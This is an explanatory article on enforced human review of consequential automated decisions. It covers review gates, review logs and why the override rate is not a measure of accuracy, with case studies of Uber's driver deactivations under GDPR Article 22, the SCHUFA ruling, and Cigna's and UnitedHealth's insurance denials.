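# Enforced human review of consequential AI decisions, and measuring accuracy from the review records

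## What enforced human review is and what it records

Enforced human review means that software holds back an AI system's output until a named person has recorded a decision on it. It matters most for consequential decisions, those that greatly affect a person's income, health, liberty, housing, credit or access to services. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as examples. Organisations that use AI for such decisions often say they keep a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of that phrase, points out that a developer can use it without saying what the human does. Whether anyone really checks the output depends a good deal on how the software works.

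### One claim, two arrangements

In an invented case, Peter Lund claims housing benefit. An AI system reads his bank statements, finds a deposit of $1,900 in June and counts it as earnings, which puts him over the income limit. It recommends refusing the claim. The deposit was a loan repayment from his sister, as anyone who opened the statement and read the payment reference would see.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes four stages, which in this case lead from the bank statement to the refusal letter: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The prediction is that Lund earns too much, and the recommendation is to refuse. The decision is the agency's refusal, and the execution is sending the letter and paying no money. Human review belongs between the recommendation and the decision. If nobody acts at that point,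 the recommendation becomes the decision.

Suppose first that the agency has a policy, set out in its handbook, that caseworkers must check every recommended refusal. The software prints letters at six every evening for all claims marked "refuse". On a quiet day, the caseworker opens Lund's file, spots the loan repayment and changes the result. But when she has ninety files in her queue, she doesn't get to him, and his letter goes out with the rest. Afterwards the agency can't tell which refusals she checked, because its database holds only a recommendation and a letter date for each one. When Lund complains, the agency can produce the handbook, but that is evidence only of what it told its staff to do.

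Now suppose the agency has a review gate, a step in the software that stops an AI output from taking effect until a named person has recorded a decision on it. Lund's letter is not sent at six o'clock. The next morning the caseworker opens the file, reads the payment reference, rejects the recommendation and types a reason. Her decision is an override, meaning any decision by a reviewer to reject or change the AI output. The letter Lund eventually receives tells him when his payments start.

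The software also adds an entry to the review log, which stores the AI output, who reviewed it, what they saw, what they decided, when and why. Lund's entry would hold the recommendation to refuse, the caseworker's name, the statement and income calculation on her screen, the word "rejected", the time (9.42 on 3 July), and her note that the June deposit was a loan repayment. His file also carries a status label, which shows that AI produced an output and whether a person has reviewed it. The label read "AI recommendation, not reviewed" overnight and changed to "AI recommendation, reviewed and rejected" at 9.42. Without the label, the next official to open the file might think a colleague had worked out the AI system's income figure.

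### What a gate can and can't force

Engineers have long called this kind of device a forcing function, meaning a constraint on what people can do with a system that prevents a particular error. In *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, Wan and Bolton (2021) give the example of a car that won't start unless the gas cap is in place, so that the driver can't pull away with the nozzle still in the tank. They call such a constraint "hard" because the machine itself blocks the mistake. "Soft" forcing functions, such as warning signs, training and rules, only make the mistake less likely, and the handbook is one of these. The review gate is a hard forcing function of the type they call an interlock, which allows actions only in the correct order.

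Hard constraints leave people less room to improvise when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. If Lund faces eviction tomorrow and the review screen is down, a caseworker with only a handbook to follow can send a letter by hand, but one behind a gate has to wait. Wan and Bolton therefore advise engineers to choose the least restrictive constraint that still prevents the error. For the benefit agency, that might mean gating refusals and letting approvals go straight through, since a claimant gains nothing from a delayed approval. This choice has a drawback for measurement, discussed below. Wan and Bolton also note that soft measures can support hard ones. For example, a line on the screen explaining why the letter is on hold may discourage staff from looking for a way around the gate.

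The gate requires a reviewer to record a decision but can't make them think about the case first. A caseworker with ninety files can click "accept" on all of them before lunch without considering any, and the log will still show ninety decisions under her name.

Pressure of work is one reason she might do this. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also includes discounting information that contradicts the output in its definition. In Lund's case that information is the payment reference, and a caseworker could see it and assume that the system had already taken it into account. The EDPS concludes that where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even though a person made the final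 choice.

### Approving, monitoring and reading the totals

People can be involved in the agency's refusals to different degrees. The caseworker who must approve each one is "in the loop". A supervisor who watches refusals on a dashboard and can stop one is "on the loop". A director who sets the targets and reads the monthly figures is "over the loop". Darapaneni and colleagues describe a typical failure for each role. Approvers start rubber-stamping when the volume rises, monitors' attention fades, and people who read totals find out about individual harm late. The director would probably never notice Lund's refusal among the perhaps several thousand in a monthly figure.

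Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these roles are of two kinds, rather than points on a sliding scale from more control to less. Their test is what happens if the person does nothing. No letter goes out if the caseworker behind the gate does nothing, so they call her role a gate. They call the supervisor's role a switch, because the letter goes out anyway. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on job titles or handbooks. By this test, the caseworker at the agency that had only a policy is a switch, although the handbook describes her as checking every case.

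Baum and Laux then argue that a person who has to act for the process to run is a component of the process. On their account, oversight is the job of someone outside the process who is prepared to monitor it and able to intervene. So a caseworker who must click "approve", and does so without judgment, isn't overseeing anything, while an attentive supervisor with real power to stop a letter might protect Lund better.

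This is a good objection to relying on the gate alone. It is weaker when the gate keeps a log, because someone else can use the log to check the reviewers. Baum and Laux themselves suggest that where the front-line person has to fill both roles, an independent overseer at a higher level can provide the missing distance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which uses accumulated data to retrain or redesign the system. In the benefit agency, the caseworker corrects Lund's claim. Someone else reads a month of override reasons, notices that "loan repayment" keeps appearing, and gets the income calculation changed.

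### Before the letter or after it

Lund might also get his review on appeal. He receives a refusal letter and writes back, and an officer looks at the statement and reverses the refusal. That officer may be just as careful as the caseworker behind the gate, but by then Lund has gone weeks without the money and may have lost the flat.

Baum and Laux distinguish reviews by whether someone can step in before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If an agency holds its refusals for a week and releases them after a batch review, it has reviewed them in time. A review ten minutes after the letters have gone out is too late, though it can still improve how the system treats future claimants.

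Appeals also cover fewer refusals than a gate does. The gate sends every refusal to a reviewer, whereas a claimant appeals only if they understand the letter, believe it is wrong and have the energy to fight it. The EDPS raises a related worry about staff checking only a sample of decisions after they take effect, because people outside the sample may live with errors that nobody finds. An agency can draw its sample at random, but claimants choose whether to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed may be very different from the share of refusals that were wrong.

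### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose the agency wants to know how good its AI system is. It has senior staff thoroughly investigate 1,000 past claims. Their finding on each claim is the reference answer, meaning the best available judgment of the right answer. The agency scores the system's output against it. The counts below are invented.

| | Ineligible on full investigation | Eligible on full investigation | Total |
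|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends refusing | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| AI recommends paying | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right:

(80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right. The flagged cases here are the recommended refusals:

80 / 120 = 67%

Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags. The true cases are the claimants who really are ineligible:

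80 / 100 = 80%

The system is 94% accurate, but one in three of its recommended refusals is wrong, and Lund's is one of those forty. Accuracy is high because most claimants are eligible and the system gets most of them right. A system that recommended paying everybody would score 90% on the same claims. Google's teaching material for developers gives a more extreme example, in which a model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but useless because the thing it is meant to detect turns up 1% of the time.

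Whether precision or recall matters more depends on who bears the harm from mistakes. Low precision hurts claimants like Lund, and low recall costs the public money. Improving one often worsens the other. If the agency raises the score needed to flag a claim, precision tends to rise and recall to fall.

If the agency gates only the refusals, the review log covers the 120 claims in the top row and none of the 880 below. The log can help the agency estimate precision but not recall, because the 20 ineligible people whom the system recommended paying never come before a reviewer.

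### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Full investigations are expensive, and few agencies would routinely carry out a thousand of them. The agency's log is available every day, and the easiest number to calculate from it is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override. Suppose the caseworkers overrode 6 of the 120 recommended refusals. The override rate is then 5%, and the reviewers agreed with the AI system 95% of the time. An annual report could easily present that 95% as the system's accuracy.

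The table shows that only 80 of the 120 recommendations were right. Even if all six overrides were correct, the caseworkers still approved 34 recommendations to refuse people who were entitled to the money.

The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, states in its guidance on diagnostic tests that "'Agreement' does not mean 'correct'". In its example, 220 patients each take a new test and an imperfect older one. The two tests agree on 211 patients (95.9%), but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. Comparing the two tests with each other would not reveal those 7 errors. They can be identified only because the example also includes a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition.

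An unbiased estimate of accuracy requires checking at least some of the cases on which the reviewer and the AI agreed. Re-examining only the disagreements, which for the agency would mean a senior officer going over the six overrides, is not enough. The FDA advises against scoring a test this way. In its example, the tests disagree on nine patients. If analysts settle those nine against the reference standard and assume that every other result was right, apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the seven errors shared by both tests remain uncorrected. Settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would also raise the figure.

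A caseworker's decision is probably a worse standard for checking accuracy than the older test. One medical test's result doesn't influence the other's, but the caseworker sees the system's recommendation before she decides, so she is likely to make mistakes on the same cases as the system.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. The FDA reworks its example with four times as many healthy patients and the same performance for both tests. The share of the older test's positives that the new test confirms drops from 90.9% to 76.8%, only because the condition is rarer. If the agency's override rate falls from 5% to 2%, the rate alone can't show whether the system improved, the caseworkers stopped reading, or an easier run of claims came in.

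The following real cases range from ride-hailing accounts to police facial recognition. The first question in each is whether anybody reviewed the output. The second is whether the reviewer could change the result, which requires time, information and authority as well as an override button. The third is what the records can prove about either, which in several cases is less than the organisation claimed.

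## Uber's driver deactivations and the legal test for human involvement

In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a collective complaint with the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. Among other things, they objected that Uber's software was cutting drivers off from the platform by itself. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 over the deactivations.

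The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it suspected fraud. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and to a permanent one if they persisted. Either way, the driver's income from Uber stopped. Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud, taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A person could plausibly have checked either suspicion, since a road closure, for example, may have forced the detour. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in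 Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told the Associated Press that the Dutch regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it didn't permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The regulator disputes the last claim with regard to low ratings.

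Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That count may be accurate, but it covers only one year of the period and one of the two triggers, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. According to Rijo, the AP has published no total of its own and set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

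### What Article 22 prohibits

The AP applied Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Regulators and courts treat this as a prohibition with exceptions, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim.

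Legal effects are easier to identify than "similarly significant" ones. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the examples of a court judgment and a decision on a pension or other benefit granted by law, so the refusal of Peter Lund's housing benefit would count. For "similarly significant" effects, the GDPR's preamble gives the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, significance depends on how strongly a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it shuts the person out of something. A driver's loss of access to the app they work through easily meets this test.

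It is less clear how minor a decision can be and still fall under Article 22. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, published by WIE International as part of a Dutch collective action, claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a trip. One trip has little effect on a driver's income, so the claim relies on the cumulative effect. It cites a preliminary estimate, from economists hired by the claimant foundation, that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they succeed, human review will be very hard to carry out, because people cannot review every trip offer.

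Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that word would let a company escape the article by having an employee click a button. Baum and Laux criticise the article on this ground, saying its test is whether a human was present in the chain, while the EU's newer AI Act requires effective oversight. That is a fair criticism of the text, but the 2018 guidelines already address much of it. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it doesn't count as human involvement.

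Article 22 has three exceptions, which allow a company to automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains that, under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

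This right to human intervention has the same weaknesses as Lund's appeal, but it is popular with lawmakers. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies around the world that restrict solely automated decisions and reports that 12 of them include this right.

### Two employees in a risk team

The AP found no human in the process. It is harder to judge a case where the company says a human was involved, and the Amsterdam courts heard one years before the fine. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber answered that software only raised the first signal. It said a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, which required staff to look at facts beyond the software's output, and that two team members had to agree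 before an account was closed.

As described, this arrangement is stronger than most, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted it in March 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" on the basis of Uber's explanation and dismissed the claim. Nobody seems to have had to show what the two employees did in any of the four cases.

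The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. It accepted that the decisions were significant, since they ended the drivers' contracts and stopped them working through the app. It also looked for signs that the risk team had influenced the outcome. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how human involvement had affected these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.

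The court had also looked beyond the individual files. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the proceedings, describes Uber's claim that staff in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words that Fountain Court Chambers (2023) quote. (One of the chambers' barristers, Jacob Turner, advised the drivers' lawyer on parts of the case.)

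The fourth driver lost. Uber said that its staff had interviewed him before deactivating his account, he did not dispute this, and the court found human intervention sufficiently plausible. That isn't a demanding standard. An interview shows that somebody at Uber spoke to the driver, but the interviewer may have decided beforehand or had no power to clear him. The driver could at least confirm or deny that the interview happened. Nobody outside the company witnesses a desk review in Kraków, so only Uber can produce evidence of it.

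The judgments do not establish whether Uber kept records of the three reviews. It may have had records and not produced them, and in the same proceedings it resisted disclosing information about its fraud detection, claiming trade secrets. The court rejected that defence too, because withholding everything was disproportionate to the secrets at stake. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

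The court issued a parallel judgment on the same day about Ola, a smaller ride-hailing company. That case was mostly about drivers' access to information, including the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola kept on them. The court repeated that human monitoring must be more than a token act, and ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. WageIndicator's summary of the ruling includes little about what Ola's staff did.

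The court limited the drivers' victory in one respect, holding that the right to an explanation of the algorithm covers only solely automated decisions. The Dutch legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš objects in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that people also need an explanation in the many cases where a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part. The ruling gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process, because drivers lose this right to learn how the score worked when there is a real reviewer.

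### When the score is already the decision

Eight months later, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of that problem. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a score.

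SCHUFA's argument had some support in the text of Article 22. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that one could read the article as not applying where a bank employee refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

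The Court of Justice's main reason was to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had also found that banks refuse a loan in almost every case where the score is too low. On those facts, the bank employee's sign-off adds very little to the decision.

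The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but the German court's finding concerned how often people depart from the machine's result, and an organisation can calculate that rate from its review log. If reviewers override 1 refusal in 500, a claimant's lawyer will use the figure to argue that the recommendation was the decision. The organisation may reply that its model is very good. Both could be true, because people can rely heavily on a good model without reviewing its output, and the legal question is how far they rely on it. The organisation would need individual log entries to show that its reviewers had examined the refusals they upheld.

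It is less certain how far the SCHUFA ruling applies within a single organisation. Lund's agency both produces the recommendation and makes the decision, so he at least knows whom to ask, and the court's concern about a gap in legal protection between two companies applies less directly.

### The UK's looser rule and its stricter word

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" is therefore in the UK statute itself, while in the EU it appears only in guidance and case law. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics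 or behaviour.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK, though. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows them if the organisation follows Article 22C, which requires it to give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps a near-prohibition only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. A British company could therefore let software suspend a driver over a suspicious detour, as long as the driver could promptly get a person to review the decision. A British benefit agency could likewise let software suspend a payment over a suspicious bank statement, but it would face the stricter rule if the software used claimants' medical files.

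Much depends on the meaning of "meaningful", which the Act doesn't define. Article 22D lets ministers clarify it in part by regulation. Until they do, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns, a merely formal human presence may be enough to avoid the safeguards. The paper considers systems that pass only the model's uncertain cases to a person, who decides them without its help. Those cases may well get meaningful review while the confident ones are approved without real scrutiny. The same process can therefore satisfy the test for some people and fail it for others, which an average across all cases would hide.

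Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It says reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, discusses the report in a post and adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have (Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*).

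The committee's condition is harder to meet than the one in the EU guidelines. A caseworker may have full authority to reject a recommendation but still be unable to form an independent view once she has read it. The software could ask for her view before displaying the AI output, though this would slow the work down. The committee also recommends a risk-based AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but the government is not obliged to adopt any of its recommendations.

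A separate argument applies to public officials in the UK and doesn't depend on data protection law. In the 1976 Tameside case, about a minister who tried to overrule a council's plans for its schools, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. An official who adopts an AI system's advice without inquiring into it has arguably failed to do so. In Lund's case, a reasonable step might be to open the bank statement or, if the model were more opaque, to find out how often it is wrong about claimants like him.

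This argument is useful because it applies to decisions made by a human, which the rules on automated decisions don't cover. However, it applies only to public bodies, not to companies like Uber. Judges also give officials wide discretion over how much to investigate, and intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An official would probably cite a heavy caseload in their defence.

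### What Uber would have needed to keep

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that proving to outsiders that a human actually made a decision is "almost impossible". That is probably true of what the reviewer was thinking, but the Amsterdam court asked only how the risk team had influenced the result, whether anyone had heard the drivers' side, and how often contact with a driver had settled a case. A company can record all of this while it is making the decision. The 2018 guidelines tell organisations to identify and record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, when they assess a system's risks.

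For each of the three drivers, a review log could have held the software's fraud signal, the names of the two employees, the trip data and messages they opened, any reply from the driver, and each employee's reason for closing the account. The log would be more useful if each employee had recorded a view before seeing the other's, because a unanimous decision means less when the second employee has only countersigned the first one's. *Unequal Uncertainty* would add how uncertain the model was, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with it. Reasons for agreeing matter here because Uber's difficulty was with cases in which its staff had agreed with the software, and many systems ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the output.

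The log would also need to include the drivers the team cleared. If Uber had shown that its staff examined, say, 1,000 fraud signals in a year and restored 150 accounts, the court would have had evidence that the team could change the outcome and sometimes did. The court still would not have known whether the other 850 drivers had committed fraud.

A company can't reliably reconstruct such entries afterwards. An employee who closed dozens of accounts in a month is unlikely to remember one of them two years later, and by then she knows which answer would help her employer. Uber's protocol satisfied one court, but on appeal it carried no more weight as evidence than the benefit agency's handbook. Even a complete log entry might not be enough if the reviewer spent only four seconds on the file, a problem that Colorado's 2026 rules address more directly.

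## Health insurance denials: what review times and appeals reveal

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the US, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported this in 2023 from internal company documents, which covered more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022. Doctors signed the denials, and Cigna kept a monthly count for each doctor. Cigna could therefore prove more easily than Uber that a person had been involved, but the same records suggest that the doctors had no time to review the claims.

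### How PxDx worked

The name is short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a clinic bills an insurer, it submits one code for what it did and another for the patient's condition. Cigna listed the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments, most of which cost a few hundred dollars. The software paid the claims that matched the list and sent the rest to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

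One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified and Cigna paid.

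The total review time follows from the two reported figures:

300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

That is two and a half working weeks for one person, spread over all the doctors who signed. The counts alone lead to much the same conclusion. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked forty eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had at most:

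1,152,000 seconds / 121,000 claims = 9.5 seconds per claim

Nobody can read a medical record and compare it with a coverage policy in that time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna described PxDx as software that matches codes and is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna also says that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims, and that most patients owe nothing extra because providers in its network shouldn't bill them for the unpaid service. The check happens after treatment, so a PxDx denial doesn't prevent care, but it does leave someone with a bill.

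Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is right that it isn't machine learning. The distinction matters little for human review, since a fixed list can be wrong about a patient just as a neural network can. Cigna's 94% figure doesn't resolve the criticism either, because it covers the claims that never reached a doctor. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx would have handled about 5 million claims in those two months, so Cigna's figure and ProPublica's could both be correct.

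A 2014 company presentation suggests that Cigna expected its doctors to disagree with the software rarely, or at a predictable rate. Officials were considering adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. An insurer can't forecast denials from old billing codes without assuming how often its reviewers will change the results.

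### Warning signs in a review log

The failure of review in PxDx was so extreme that the number of denials and the period they covered are enough to show it. Most failures are less obvious, and finding them takes several measures.

Review time is the time between a reviewer opening a case and recording a decision. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is more useful than the mean. Suppose a reviewer spends one second on each of 99 denials and leaves the hundredth open during a two-hour lunch. Her mean review time is 73 seconds and her median is one second. But the median can also hide rushed decisions. A reviewer who reads sixty files properly and signs off on forty without reading them will have a median that looks normal, so it helps to also count the decisions that took less than some minimum time. Both measures can still mislead, because a few seconds may be enough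 for a duplicate claim, and a file can stay open for ten minutes while nobody reads it.

Batch approvals appear in the log as many decisions with the same timestamp or under a single signature. A reviewer who records fifty denials in the same second may have read the files carefully beforehand, so the log should also record when the reviewer opened each file. Staff who know about the check for identical timestamps can easily evade it by clicking fifty times instead of once.

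The override rate is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Suppose two insurers each use software that proposes 1,000 denials, and that every override is correct.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proposed denials that are wrong | 12 | 200 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong denials that reviewers override | 83% | 5% |

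The last row is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers override. Insurers A and B have identical override rates, even though A has a good model and attentive reviewers while B has a bad model and ineffective reviewers. Neither insurer can tell which position it is in without an estimate of the software's error rate that is independent of its reviewers.

Once insurer B has that estimate, review times can help explain the problem. If the median review takes two seconds, the reviewers aren't reading. If it takes six minutes, they may be reading and then deferring to the software, or they may lack the information or authority to disagree, and giving them more time won't help much. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake in either case, because reviewers who have to reject 5% of outputs can pick cases at random.

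### What a successful appeal proves

People outside an insurer rarely see its review log, so they tend to judge its denials by the results of appeals. The best counts come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover roughly half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. These plans often require prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

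It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But the 80.7% applies only to the denials that somebody appealed:

4.1 million × 11.5% = about 472,000 appealed

472,000 × 80.7% = about 381,000 reversed

381,000 / 4.1 million = 9.3% of all denials

Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million denials. If we assume that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the error rate among all denials depends almost entirely on those unappealed cases.

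| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Total wrong denials | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 million | 9% |
| 10% | 0.74 million | 18% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 54% |
| 100% | 4.0 million | 98% |

The true error rate would be 80.7% only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. That is unlikely because patients, like benefit claimants, choose whether to appeal. Some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or decide that a $350 bill isn't worth the trouble. Cigna expected only 5% of PxDx denials to be appealed.

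The assumption behind the table is also too simple. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document, so the insurer may have been right to refuse it with the information it had. An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial, as happened in van Terheyden's first appeal.

Reversal rates also depend on how the appeals system works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate was only 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason, which KFF takes from the health department's inspector general, is that a Medicare Advantage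 denial goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds it, so insurers have a motive to examine the appeal closely first. A high reversal rate could therefore reflect thorough review of appeals as well as careless denials.

The 2025 figure covers only six insurers and only standard requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% isn't evidence of improvement. The new disclosure rules also let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate might have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

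### The nH Predict lawsuit

People have similarly misread the best-known lawsuit over AI and insurance. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) describes the background. nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023.

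The law firm AGG quotes the complaint as alleging that UnitedHealth knew its model had "a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. Potter explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. If both figures are accurate, then of 10,000 patients denied coverage, 20 appeal and 18 win. Those 18 reversals are a reason to investigate the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed, but they can't establish that 9,000 of the 10,000 denials were wrong.

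UnitedHealth says that doctors make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) who may approve care but not deny it. When they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, doctors who review the patient's clinical information individually. The company calls nH Predict a support tool for planning care.

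If this is accurate, it is far more review than PxDx denials received. But it doesn't show how much the tool influenced which cases reached the doctors, and when. According to internal documents cited by Potter, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it could be disciplined. A coordinator with that target has a reason to refer a patient when the predicted days run out, whatever the patient's condition. The doctor would then be reviewing a case that was referred because of the prediction.

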